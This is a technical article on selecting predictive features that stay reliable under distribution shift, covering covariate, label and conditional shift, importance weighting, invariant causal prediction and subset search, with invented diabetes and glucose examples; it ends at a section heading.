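# Choosing predictive features that hold up when deployment conditions differ from training

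## What can change between training and deployment?

A predictive model estimates something unknown, such as whether a person has a disease, from known facts, such as age and weight. Analysts fit the model to past cases in which they know the answer, then use it on new ones. The new cases often come from another place, year or group of people, and the model usually does worse on them. Researchers call this problem distribution shift. Choosing the right inputs, or features, may be part of the remedy. Analysts can give the model only a few variables that, according to theory or causal knowledge, drive the outcome, or they can give it every recorded variable.

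Medical studies have tended to recruit white participants, but the resulting models are used for all patients. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) reproduced this change with data from a telephone survey in which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention interview more than 400,000 adults a year. They trained classifiers on white non-Hispanic respondents and tested them on everyone else. The classifiers predicted whether a respondent had ever been told they have diabetes, using inputs such as weight, smoking, diet, exercise, income and other illnesses. XGBoost, a standard method that adds up many small decision trees, classified 87.7% of new white non-Hispanic respondents correctly and 83.2% of the others.

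A domain is a set of conditions with its own distribution of data, such as a hospital, a country or a decade. Here, each domain is a racial or ethnic group. In-domain accuracy is accuracy on new cases from the training domains (87.7%), and out-of-domain accuracy is accuracy on cases from a domain not used in training (83.2%). The shift gap is out-of-domain accuracy minus in-domain accuracy, here about −4.5 percentage points. XGBoost uses empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train a model. ERM pools the n training cases and picks the rule f with the lowest average error, (1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)), where ℓ is a penalty for wrong predictions. The formula has no term for the deployment domain.

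The shift gap is easy to misread because it can partly reflect a change in how common the outcome is. Five of the methods in the comparison, all designed to carry over to new domains, each scored 87.3% in-domain and 82.6% out-of-domain. They most likely predicted "no diabetes" for everyone, which would produce those scores if 12.7% of the white respondents and 17.4% of the others had a diagnosis. A rule that ignores its inputs would then have a gap of −4.7 points, and XGBoost beat it by less than one point in either domain. Much of the drop in accuracy probably comes from diabetes being more common in the deployment groups. Across 15 prediction tasks, Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.7 between the size of the gap and the change in how common the outcome was.

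### Covariate, label and conditional shift

If X is the inputs and Y is the outcome, their joint distribution is P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X). P(X) describes how common each combination of inputs is, and P(Y | X) is the risk of diabetes for people with given inputs. If two domains differ, at least one of these factors differs. The tables below use invented figures and a single yes-or-no input so that the arithmetic is easy to follow.

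In covariate shift P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. Suppose obesity is more common in the deployment domain, but carries the same risk there:

| Covariate shift | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with obesity | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Diabetes rate among people with obesity | 20% | 20% |
| Diabetes rate among people without obesity | 4% | 4% |
| Diabetes rate overall | 10% | 14% |

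A change in the mix of patients can raise the overall rate of a disease although nothing about the disease has changed. This is an example of covariate shift, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls the natural assumption where the inputs cause the outcome. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) justifies this on the grounds that a mechanism of nature usually works the same way whatever its input. For example, the machinery that splices genetic messages in cells is plausibly much the same across species, even though the sequences it cuts differ.

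Label shift starts from the other factorisation, P(X, Y) = P(Y) P(X | Y). P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. It suits inputs that are consequences of the outcome. Diabetes raises the risk of high blood pressure, so suppose that it does so equally in both domains, but that more people have diabetes in the second:

| Label shift | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes rate overall | 10% | 16% |
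| High blood pressure among people with diabetes | 75% | 75% |
| High blood pressure among people without diabetes | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Diabetes rate among people with high blood pressure | 20% | 30% |
| Diabetes rate among people with normal blood pressure | 4% | 6.7% |

The last two rows follow from Bayes's rule. For people with high blood pressure in the deployment domain, the rate is (0.75 × 0.16) / (0.75 × 0.16 + 0.333 × 0.84) = 30%. A model that learned 20% in training therefore underestimates their risk. Correcting it requires only one new number, the overall rate in the deployment domain, which is enough to recompute the rest.

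Conditional shift, which many papers call concept shift, is any change in P(Y | X). Label shift nearly always brings one about, as the blood-pressure table shows, but in general there is no simple formula for undoing it. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) rates it the hardest kind of shift for any learning system, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and outcome. Suppose obesity is equally common in both domains, while a family history of diabetes, which is not among the risk factors that Gardner and colleagues took from the survey, is twice as common in the second:

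| Conditional shift | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with obesity | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Diabetes rate among people with obesity | 20% | 30% |
| Diabetes rate among people without obesity | 4% | 6% |
| Diabetes rate overall | 10% | 15% |

This table combines four diabetes rates that are the same in both domains. Among people with a family history, 40% of those with obesity and 8% of those without it have diabetes. Among people with no family history, the rates are 10% and 2%. The only difference between the domains is that one third of people have a family history in training and two thirds do in deployment. If the model takes family history as a second input, the conditional shift becomes plain covariate shift.

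So whether the relation between inputs and outcome changes depends on which inputs are in the model. This is the basic reason the choice of features might matter. It also suggests that conditional shift should be common wherever records leave out relevant variables. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the frequency of such shifts in tabular data (rows of cases, columns of variables) to missing variables and hidden confounders. In image recognition, by contrast, people label a given picture consistently, and most of the change is in P(X). *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) gives the same explanation. A change in measurement will also cause conditional shift. The outcome in the diabetes survey is a diagnosis that the respondent remembers, so a domain with few doctors would show less diabetes at every weight,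 even if people there were no healthier.

Gardner and colleagues expect nearly every real-world shift to be an unknown mixture of covariate, label and conditional shift. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists another type, subpopulation shift, in which the training and deployment data contain the same groups in different proportions.

### Overlap

Training data overlap with deployment when they cover the input values that occur in deployment. Without overlap, a model must extrapolate, and good training data may help little. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that even when P(Y | X) is constant, a rule fitted to finite data may be accurate only where the training cases were dense.

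Overlap also limits what anyone can find out about a shift after the fact. If no white respondent in the survey had a certain combination of weight, age and income, the data cannot show whether that combination carries the same risk in other groups. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, built their method around this limit. One of their models predicted employment from census data. It was right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where they had trained it, and for 61% in Maryland. To explain such a drop they compare the training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q by way of a shared distribution S, which puts most weight on inputs that are common in both (its density is proportional to pq / (p + q), where p and q are the densities of the inputs in the two domains). Let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's average error on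 people with inputs x in each domain. Then

error in Q − error in P = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]),

where E_S, for example, is an average over people whose inputs follow S. Read from left to right, the sum moves in three steps. It changes the mix of people from the training mix to the shared one, then swaps the training relation between inputs and outcome for the deployment relation while holding the mix fixed, and finally moves on to the deployment mix. Only the middle step measures conditional shift.

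For the diabetes classifier, a large value in the first step would mean that the deployment groups contain more of the kinds of people who were already hard to classify among white respondents. Reweighting the training cases may then help. A large value in the last step would mean that the deployment groups include kinds of people who are rare in the training data, and the remedy would be to survey more of them. If the middle step is the largest, people with the same answers have different risks of diabetes in the two domains. Cai and colleagues then suggest either collecting new labelled data or looking for extra variables that make the relation similar in both domains, as family history did in the invented example. The diagnosis needs some labelled cases from the deployment domain, enough to evaluate a model but not necessarily enough to train one.

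Analysts often have to build a model without any data from the deployment domain, a setting called domain generalisation. In domain adaptation, they have some deployment data, typically inputs without outcomes. The survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) defines the two settings this way, and *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013) made the same distinction earlier. For diabetes, adaptation would mean that analysts could see other groups' answers about weight and smoking while building the model, but not their diagnoses. Gardner and colleagues assumed the harder setting, domain generalisation.

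### Causes, effects, confounders and proxies

In a causal graph, each variable is a point and each arrow is a direct causal influence. The causal parents of diabetes are the variables with arrows into it. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) checked the survey's features against the medical literature and count former smoking among the causes. Arrows run from diabetes to its effects, such as high blood pressure, which are called anti-causal features when used as inputs. A confounder is a common cause of two variables. For example, poverty can lead people to smoke and can also raise their risk of diabetes through diet, so part of the association between smoking and diabetes is due to poverty. A proxy does not cause the outcome but carries information about an unmeasured cause. For example, the state a respondent lives in does not affect their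 insulin, but it is informative about local food and habits.

Nastl and Hardt treat health insurance as an effect of diabetes, because the cost of treatment gives patients a reason to get covered. In a country that insures everybody, the association between the two disappears. A spurious correlation is an association that helps prediction in training but can weaken or reverse elsewhere. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) considers inputs that mix causes and effects, and states that covariate shift can hold for them only if the domain has no direct influence on the effects. Insurance fails this condition because the domain affects it directly through the law, but blood pressure might meet it. An invariant feature set is a set of inputs given which the outcome has the same distribution in every domain considered. It may contain effects as well as causes.

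### Few predictors or many

Analysts can choose between a few mechanistic predictors (inputs, or transformations of inputs, picked because theory explains how they act on the outcome) and the standard feature set, the full collection of variables customarily available in a field. In causal theory, the small set is preferable under two conditions. For diabetes, the inputs must include every causal parent of the disease, and the parents must produce it in the same way in every domain. P(Y | X) then stays the same however much the inputs change. Records seldom include every parent. When one is missing, such as family history, the effects and proxies that a strict selection discards may be the best remaining evidence about it. In practice, "causal features" therefore means the measured parents, or the best guess at them. Nastl and Hardt were confident about only four of 25 features for diabetes,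 and they accept that such a cautious selection may leave out real causes.

"Mechanistic" has at least three meanings in this literature, and they can classify the same variable differently. The strictest meaning covers only the causal parents of the outcome. A looser one covers variables close to the process that produces the outcome. Blood glucose is far closer to diabetes than education is. But high glucose is a result of the disease and part of how doctors define it, so a selection restricted to causal parents would drop glucose and keep education, which Nastl and Hardt class as a cause.

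In the remaining meaning, theory suggests how to transform data already recorded. For example, body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height, rests on the idea that what matters is how heavy people are for their size. It adds no information to weight and height, and a flexible model with enough cases could learn something close to it unaided. The formula can help when cases are scarce. If the training data include few very tall people, a model that uses raw weight and height has to extrapolate how much weight is too much for them, whereas the index puts them on a scale that the model has already learned from everyone else. Whether this improves the predictions depends on whether the theory is right about tall people.

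## Can the choice of features matter when the rule linking inputs to outcome is unchanged?

Extra features cannot hurt in the ideal case, where only P(X) changes, the training data overlap with deployment, and the model is flexible enough and has enough data to learn P(Y | X) accurately. The best prediction for a person with inputs x depends only on P(Y | X = x), so the best rule in training is also the best rule in deployment. Any rule that uses a subset of the inputs is also a rule on the full set that ignores the rest, so the best rule on the full set is at least as accurate as the best rule on the subset.

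For squared error, the cost of keeping only a subset X_S has an exact form:

E[Var(Y | X_S)] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[Var(E[Y | X] | X_S)],

where the averages run over the deployment domain. The last term is never negative. It is zero only if the dropped features make no difference to the expected outcome once the others are known. In the earlier example of covariate shift, where obesity became more common but carried the same risk, a model that knows who has obesity has a mean squared error of 0.114 in deployment. A model with no inputs predicts the training rate of 10% for everyone, and its error is 0.122.

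### When dropping a feature can still help

The argument breaks down if the model has the wrong form, if overlap is missing or if data are scarce.

A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces P(Y | X). Suppose that diabetes is more common among people who sleep very little or very long, and that an analyst fits a straight line to sleep, scored −1, 0 and 1. The figures are invented:

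| | Short sleep | Normal sleep | Long sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes rate, both domains | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of people in training | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Share of people in deployment | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Prediction of the line fitted in training | 10.2% | 13.9% | 17.6% |
| Prediction of a model without sleep | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Long sleepers outnumber short sleepers in training, so the fitted line slopes upwards. Its root-mean-square error against the true rates is 4.4 percentage points in training and 6.8 in deployment. The model without sleep has an error of 5.0 points in both. Dropping sleep therefore improves predictions in deployment, even though the relation between sleep and diabetes is the same in training and deployment. A model with a separate rate for each group would have been better still.

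Missing overlap creates a different problem, because predictions for inputs with no training data depend on the model's form. Suppose the diabetes rate rose steadily from 10% in 2015 to 12% in 2019, and an analyst uses the calendar year as an input to predict the rate in 2025. A linear trend gives 15%, while a model without the year gives the training average of 11%. The model without the year is closer if the rate stopped rising in 2019, but the linear trend is exactly right if the rise continued at the same pace. The analyst cannot tell from the training data which of these happened.

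When data are scarce, the choice of features can matter because each input adds a coefficient to estimate. In linear regression with n training cases, independent standard normal inputs and noise of variance 1, dropping an input lowers the expected error only if its true coefficient is smaller than about 1/√n. With 10,000 cases the threshold is 0.01, so only an almost useless input is worth dropping. But keeping a useless input can add more error when the deployment data shift. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, analyse logistic regression with d inputs when the deployment data move a distance r in a direction that has no effect on the outcome. The excess error (the error above that of the true rule) then grows as (d + r²)/n. The r² term arises because the fitted model gives the irrelevant direction a small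 coefficient by chance, which the shift magnifies. Analysts who knew that the direction was irrelevant could drop it and avoid that term.

### Weighting the training cases

Analysts can also correct a misspecified model without dropping anything. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, gave more weight to the training cases that resemble deployment. With p and q as the densities of the inputs in training and deployment, the average loss in deployment is

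E_Q[ℓ] = ∫ q(x) E[ℓ | x] dx = ∫ p(x) · (q(x)/p(x)) · E[ℓ | x] dx = E_P[w(X) ℓ], with w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

The derivation assumes covariate shift, which makes E[ℓ | x] the same in both domains, and overlap, which ensures p(x) > 0 wherever q(x) > 0. Importance weighting therefore replaces the ordinary training objective with (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)). In the sleep example, the weights are 4 for short sleepers, 1 for normal sleepers and 0.25 for long sleepers. The weighted line slopes downwards and misses the deployment rates by 4.4 points, so it predicts them better than the model without sleep.

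Analysts rarely know the weights w, so they often estimate them by training a classifier to distinguish deployment inputs from training inputs and converting its predicted odds into weights. This requires inputs, but not outcomes, from the deployment domain, so it is impossible in pure domain generalisation, where no deployment data are available.

If the model is correctly specified, a maximum-likelihood fit, which chooses the parameters θ that minimise the average of −log p_θ(y | x), does not need weights on the training examples. In *Lecture 3*, a set of course slides, Tian (2024) gives a short proof and credits the first analysis to Shimodaira. Let θ* be the true parameters. At any x, the expected loss under θ minus the expected loss under θ* equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predicted distributions, which is never negative. So θ* is the best choice at every x, and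 therefore for any mix of x values. Because weights change only the mix, θ* is still the best choice with them, but the estimate is noisier.

Shimodaira established that the unweighted fit is the most efficient of the weighted-likelihood methods in large samples. Ge and colleagues extended this to finite samples and all possible methods, proving that none beats the unweighted fit by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Their proof does not require q(x)/p(x) to be bounded. In linear regression with d standard normal inputs whose means shift, the excess error is proportional to d plus the sum of the squared shifts. For 20 inputs that each shift by 0.5, this is 20 + 5 = 25, compared with 20 without a shift, so a quarter more data makes up the difference.

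Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are so expressive that they are approximately well specified. But their theorem gives limited support for leaving large neural networks unweighted, because it requires the number of cases to exceed a polynomial in the number of parameters, d. For logistic regression, this threshold grows at least as fast as d⁴, though they say it may be higher than necessary. They also cite an earlier proof that unweighted training is suboptimal for a broad class of kernel methods, which have no fixed number of parameters. Under misspecification, they show that the unweighted fit can converge to the wrong answer even with unlimited cases, while the weighted fit converges to the best available one.

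### The cost of weighting on many features

Weighting reduces the effective sample size even when analysts know the weights exactly. If a few cases have very large weights, the fit depends mostly on them. The effective share of the sample is (Σ wᵢ)² / (n Σ wᵢ²), which approaches 1/E_P[w²] as n grows. In the sleep example it is 47%, so 10,000 weighted cases provide about as much information as 4,700 unweighted ones.

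Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, work out the share for d independent standard normal inputs whose means all shift by λ. For one input, w(x) = exp(λx − λ²/2) and E_P[w²] = exp(λ²). The inputs are independent, so these factors multiply, and the effective share is exp(−dλ²). With λ = 0.5 it is exp(−0.25d):

| Number of inputs | Effective share | What 10,000 cases count as |
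|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 7,788 |
| 5 | 29% | 2,865 |
| 10 | 8.2% | 821 |
| 20 | 0.7% | 67 |

The unweighted fit scored 25 in the 20-input regression. With weights, Shimodaira's large-sample variance formula gives about 3,300. Weighting would be a serious mistake there because the linear model is correct and weights can't improve it.

Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding a feature never raises the effective share. The weight for a subset of features is the average of the full weight among people who share the same values on that subset, and averaging removes variation. The effective share can fall even if the added features are irrelevant to the outcome. In one of their simulations, the outcome depended on a single input, and decision trees were trained on a million cases with the true weights. Adding irrelevant inputs increased the trees' errors.

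Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, calculate this penalty for a deliberately crude model that predicts the same probability for everyone. Each input is uniform between 0 and 1 in training, and its density tilts towards one end in deployment by an amount τ between −1 and 1. Each irrelevant input that shifts multiplies the main term of the weighted fit's error by 1 + τ²/3. With 19 such inputs at τ = 0.5, that term is about 4.6 times as large. Computing the weights from the relevant input alone avoids the penalty. Using no weights also avoids it, but if the relevant input shifts, the unweighted model has an error that more data cannot remove.

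Results on real data support the same conclusion, though incompletely. Maia Polo and Vicente took ten public datasets and padded seven of them with random noise, so that each had at least 32 features. They split the data to bring the effective share below 1%, and kept the 75 splits per dataset that hurt a decision tree's performance most. With all features, weighting with the true weights gave a larger average error than not weighting in 19 of 20 comparisons (regression and classification on each dataset). When they selected features first and then estimated the weights, the error was lower than that of the unweighted full set in 15 of 20. On one housing dataset, the mean squared error was 50% above the unweighted full-set figure with true weights on all features, and 16% below it with selection and estimated weights. They chose decision trees because these cope fairly well with irrelevant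 inputs. They did not test the selected features without weights, so selection alone may explain some of the gain.

Jiao and colleagues did run that comparison, although they used a neural network to compress the inputs instead of choosing a subset. On five of six datasets, compressed inputs without weights beat the original inputs with weights. On the Blood dataset, accuracy was 50.6% with weighted original inputs and 63.0% with unweighted compressed ones. Adding weights computed from the compressed inputs raised it to 74.4%. Across the six datasets, such weights added between 1.6 and 11.4 points to the unweighted result. With image networks pretrained on a large photo collection, however, their method was less accurate than ordinary ERM on three of four deployment domains.

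A common compromise is to raise each weight to a power between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best amount of correction depends on how severe the shift is, how extreme the largest weights are, how accurately analysts can estimate them, how noisy the outcome is and how wrong the model is, none of which analysts know in advance.

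### Covariate shift is a property of a feature set

Everything so far assumes that P(Y | X) is stable for the full set of inputs. As the family-history example showed, P(Y | X_S) may still change for a subset. If R stands for the dropped features, then

P(Y | x_S) = Σ_r P(Y | x_S, r) P(r | x_S).

The first factor is the stable rule, but the second belongs to the distribution of the inputs, which can change under covariate shift.

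Suppose that 20% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers over 50 have diabetes, and 4% and 2% of those under 50, in both domains. In training most smokers are older, and in deployment most are younger:

| | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of smokers over 50 | 75% | 25% |
| Share of non-smokers over 50 | 25% | 75% |
| Diabetes rate among smokers | 16% | 8% |
| Diabetes rate among non-smokers | 4% | 8% |

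A model that uses only smoking learns that smokers have four times the risk of non-smokers, but in deployment the two groups have the same risk. If the model also used age, the rule linking its inputs to risk would be the same in training and deployment.

The opposite can happen with an effect of diabetes, such as health insurance. Suppose 20% of people with obesity have diabetes in both the training and deployment countries. In the training country, 90% of those with diabetes have insurance, as do 60% of the others. The diabetes rate among insured people with obesity is therefore (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 27%. The deployment country insures everyone, so the rate there is 20%. Adding insurance to the features thus replaces a stable rule, P(Y | obesity), with an unstable one, P(Y | obesity, insurance). Dropping insurance improves the predictions even with unlimited data and a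 perfectly flexible model, which would be impossible if P(Y | obesity, insurance) were stable.

According to Jiao and colleagues, the rule given the retained inputs is stable if P(Y | X) is stable for the full set of inputs and, in the training domain, the discarded information adds nothing about the outcome once the retained inputs are known. Dropping age in the smoking example violates the second condition. Jiao and colleagues measure the resulting instability by averaging the absolute difference between the two domains' probabilities over deployment cases. In this example, it is 6 percentage points if half the people in deployment smoke. Methods that compress inputs without using the outcome are a particular risk. Maia Polo and Vicente warn that principal components analysis, which keeps the directions in which the inputs vary most, may discard useful information and make the rule unstable.

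Analysts can use training data alone to check whether discarded information matters. Checking whether the full feature set was stable to begin with is harder, because tests for invariant sets need data from several domains.

### Safe elimination under a range of shifts

Hanada, Akahane and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Distributionally Robust Feature Selection under Covariate Shift*, consider a manufacturer deciding which sensors to build into a device. Each buyer will later fit a model to their own conditions using the device's sensors. The manufacturer does not know those conditions and wants to leave out only sensors that no buyer's model would use.

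Each buyer minimises Σ wᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, b₀ + xᵢ·b) + λ Σ |bⱼ|, where λ is now the strength of a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The weights wᵢ describe the buyer's conditions. They average 1, and each lies between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. "Safe" means that an eliminated feature would have had a coefficient of zero under every set of weights in this range, so removing it changes no buyer's model. This guarantee holds exactly for the data at hand and does not depend on having a large sample. However, the method may keep features that no buyer needs.

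There are infinitely many possible sets of weights, so the manufacturer cannot try them all. For squared error, the method works as follows:

1. Fit the model once with every weight equal to 1, and record αᵢ = 2(yᵢ − ŷᵢ), twice the residual, for each case.
2. Use a known property of the penalty. Under weights w, feature j has a zero coefficient if |Σ wᵢ αᵢ(w) xᵢⱼ| < λ, where αᵢ(w) is the same quantity for the refitted model. Roughly, a feature enters the model only if it is sufficiently correlated with what the model leaves unexplained.
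3. Bound αᵢ(w) without refitting. The duality gap G is the difference between the value of the objective at a trial solution and a lower bound on its minimum. The vector of αᵢ(w) lies within √(4G/(1 − δ)) of the vector of αᵢ/wᵢ.
4. Combine these into an upper limit on the sum in step 2, namely |Σ αᵢ xᵢⱼ| + √(Σ wᵢ² xᵢⱼ² · 4G/(1 − δ)), and replace Σ wᵢ² xᵢⱼ² and G with upper bounds that hold for all allowed weights. Discard the feature if the result is below λ.

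The bounds in the last step come from setting half the weights to 1 − δ and half to 1 + δ, with the larger weights on the larger terms. Finding these bounds only requires sorting the cases, and the total computing time grows as d · n log n.

Hanada and colleagues applied the method to 16 public datasets with between 12 and 2,000 features. It eliminated more features when the range of shifts was narrow and the penalty was strong. They did not measure predictive accuracy, since safe elimination leaves the fitted models unchanged. They tested only tiny shifts. The total change in the weights, about nδ, was capped at 1, so no single weight could change by more than about 1/n, which is 0.2% for a housing dataset with 506 cases and 0.002% for the largest dataset. The sleep example needs a weight of 4, but the method requires δ below 1, which keeps every weight below 2. Even shifting the mean of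 one standard normal input by 0.5 gives about 5% of training cases a weight above 2.

The method also assumes that P(Y | X) is stable for the full set of features. It keeps buyers from going without a sensor they need, but it could retain a feature like health insurance, which leads to wrong predictions in deployment even though it predicts well in training.

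## How can features that stay predictive across conditions be found?

If P(Y | X) is not stable for the full set of features, it may still be stable for a subset. Analysts with data from several domains can search for such a subset. Causal theory suggests that the direct causes of the outcome should form one.

### Why causal parents are the safest inputs

Suppose that S is an invariant feature set. Under squared error, the best prediction from S alone is f_S(x) = E[Y | X_S = x_S]. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove that

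f_S ∈ argmin_f sup_{P ∈ 𝒫} E_P[(Y − f(X))²].

Here f ranges over the continuous functions of all the features, and 𝒫 contains every distribution in which Y depends on X_S as it did in training. So no such function has a smaller worst-case error over 𝒫 than f_S, however it uses the other features.

The causal parents form such a set if analysts have measured all of them, no unmeasured variable influences both the outcome and its parents, and deployment does not change the outcome's own mechanism. Deployment may change anything else, including how the outcome affects other variables. Analysts cannot use training data to check that the mechanism stays the same, because they have not seen the deployment domain. The theorem also treats f_S as known, but in practice analysts must estimate it, and the estimate may be poor without overlap. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues mostly avoid that difficulty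 by working with linear relations.

The proof starts with any distribution Q in 𝒫 and constructs a distribution P, also in 𝒫, in which the outcome and the features in S have the same joint distribution as in Q, while the other features are noise, independent of both. Because the other features carry no information under P, no rule f can have lower error there than f_S. And f_S has the same error under P as under Q, because it uses only the features in S. So for every Q, any rule f has an error in some domain at least as high as the error of f_S in Q.

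This argument requires 𝒫 to contain a domain in which every feature outside S is useless. If only some mechanisms can change, there may be no such domain. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) points out that, in that case, the predictor using all the stable features may not have the smallest worst-case error. It proposes estimating the worst-case error of each stable subset and choosing the subset with the lowest.

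An invented example shows what the guarantee costs. Let X be a person's weight, Y their blood glucose and Z their spending on diabetes treatment, all measured as deviations from the average. Glucose is Y = X + ε and spending is Z = kY + η, where k depends on local prices and the noise terms ε and η each have variance 1. In country A, k is 1 and weight has variance 1. In country B, k is 2 and weight has variance 4. Ordinary least squares on equal numbers of people from both countries predicts glucose as 0.31 × weight + 0.38 × spending:

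| Mean squared error | Country A | Country B | New country, k = 0 | New country, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight and spending | 0.62 | 0.22 | 1.63 | 0.34 |
| Weight only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Weight has variance 1 in the new countries. If treatment is free in the new country, k is 0, spending is pure noise and the causal predictor is more accurate. But the model with both features is more accurate for any k between 0.55 and 3.85. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that in models of this form the causal predictor is also more accurate on average if k varies around zero, or if it varies enough around some other mean. In this example, if the mean is 1.5, the standard deviation of k across new countries must exceed about 1.5 for the causal predictor to be more accurate on average.

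### Invariant causal prediction

Analysts often do not know which features are causes. Invariant causal prediction (ICP), which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, introduced, tries to find them by reversing the argument. Since the outcome behaves the same in every domain given its causes, any set of features that fails this test cannot be the full set of causes. The faster of their two versions works as follows:

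1. Choose a subset of the features and regress the outcome on it, pooling the cases from all domains.
2. Test whether the residuals in each domain have the same mean and variance as those in the other domains. Reject the subset if the p-value, corrected for the number of tests, is below a level α such as 5%.
3. Repeat this for all 2^p subsets of the p features, including the empty one.
4. Return only the features that appear in every accepted subset.

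With unlimited data from countries A and B, the best linear fits within each country are:

| Features | Coefficients in A | Coefficients in B | Residual variance in A | Residual variance in B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.00 | 5.00 | Reject |
| Weight | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Accept |
| Spending | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.24 | Reject |
| Weight, spending | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Reject |

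Only the subset containing weight alone passes, so ICP returns weight.

With probability at least 1 − α, every feature ICP returns is a causal parent. This holds because the true set of parents is among the subsets tested, and a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. If that set passes, the intersection of all passing subsets can contain only true parents. ICP therefore needs no correction for the number of subsets tested. Peters and colleagues found that ICP kept the rate of false selections at or below 5% in 100 simulated settings, while each competing method reached 40% or more in some settings.

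The guarantee doesn't cover parents that ICP misses, so an empty answer always satisfies it. Empty answers are common. The domains may be too similar. If countries A and B differed only in the price of treatment, glucose would have the same distribution in both, so the empty subset would pass and the intersection would be empty however many people the analysts surveyed. Near-duplicate features can also empty the intersection. With limited data, the subset containing only weight and the subset containing only waist size might both pass, and they have no feature in common. The answer can also be empty because a parent is unmeasured and every subset fails.

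Peters and colleagues also give an example in which two causes cancel out. The outcome is the sum of both causes plus noise, and the second cause equals the negative of the first, plus noise. Fixing either cause at its average leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged, so the empty subset passes again.

More varied domains help ICP identify parents. In a linear model with normal noise, Peters and colleagues prove that ICP can identify all the parents if, for each feature, an intervention in some domain moves that feature alone away from its average. Two domains are enough if the second randomly rescales the noise in every feature. Adding a domain never shrinks the set of parents that ICP can identify, but the set can't grow if the new domain is a copy of an old one.

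The other obstacle is the number of subsets. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, but the 25 features in the diabetes survey have about 34 million. Analysts can stop early if the empty subset passes or if the accepted subsets have no feature in common, because the method will then select no features. They can also limit subset size, or first pick promising features with a method such as the lasso (regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero). If this step keeps all the parents with probability 1 − α, the overall guarantee weakens to 1 − 2α.

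### Subset selection for transfer

An analyst who wants accurate predictions has little use for an empty set. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues therefore changed the last step. Their subset search also tests every subset for invariance, but it returns the accepted subset with the lowest error on held-out training cases. The result may include effects of the outcome. In the example, the difference depends on how countries A and B differ:

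| What differs between A and B | Accepted subsets | ICP returns | Subset search returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four | Nothing | Weight, spending |
| Price of treatment | None; weight | Nothing | Weight |
| Spread of weight | Weight; weight and spending | Weight | Weight, spending |
| Both | Weight | Weight | Weight |

(In the "accepted subsets" column, "none" is the subset with no features.)

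The third row shows the main danger of this approach, which is that the search can exclude a feature only if its relation to the outcome changes within the training data. Prices were the same in both training countries, so the data gave no reason to exclude spending. If k was 1 in both, the chosen model would have an error of 0.5 in training but 1.5 in a country with free treatment, compared with 1.0 for weight alone.

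Small samples make this worse because the test then has little power and accepts nearly every subset. Wrongly accepted subsets can only remove features from ICP's output, but they can introduce an unstable feature into the subset search, and the lowest-error rule will often favour it. The search's result therefore depends heavily on the rejection threshold. As the threshold approaches zero, the search accepts every subset and selects all the features, as ERM does.

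In simulations with six features, three of them causes, the search matched a regression on the true causes once it had more than five training domains with 4,000 cases each. It took 0.07 seconds with six features and 1.6 seconds with ten. For 30 features, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues used a greedy version that adds or removes one feature at a time. This took 1.2 seconds but isn't guaranteed to find the best subset.

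They also tested the subset search on yeast, using measurements of 6,170 genes in 160 normal samples and 1,479 samples in which experimenters had deleted one gene. They predicted one gene's activity from ten others, then tested the model on a sample in which one of those ten was deleted. When the deleted gene was a cause of the target, ordinary regression on all ten worked well. When it was not, that regression often failed badly, and predicting the average did comparatively well. The subset search gave reasonable predictions in both cases. On a dataset about schools, it did only as well as pooling all the data, perhaps because the schools were too alike.

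Magliacane and colleagues (2018) took a related approach that allows for unmeasured confounders but also uses inputs from the deployment domain. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) describes this approach as using conditional independence tests to search for a subset of features that has the same relation to the outcome in training and deployment.

### Selection from a known causal graph

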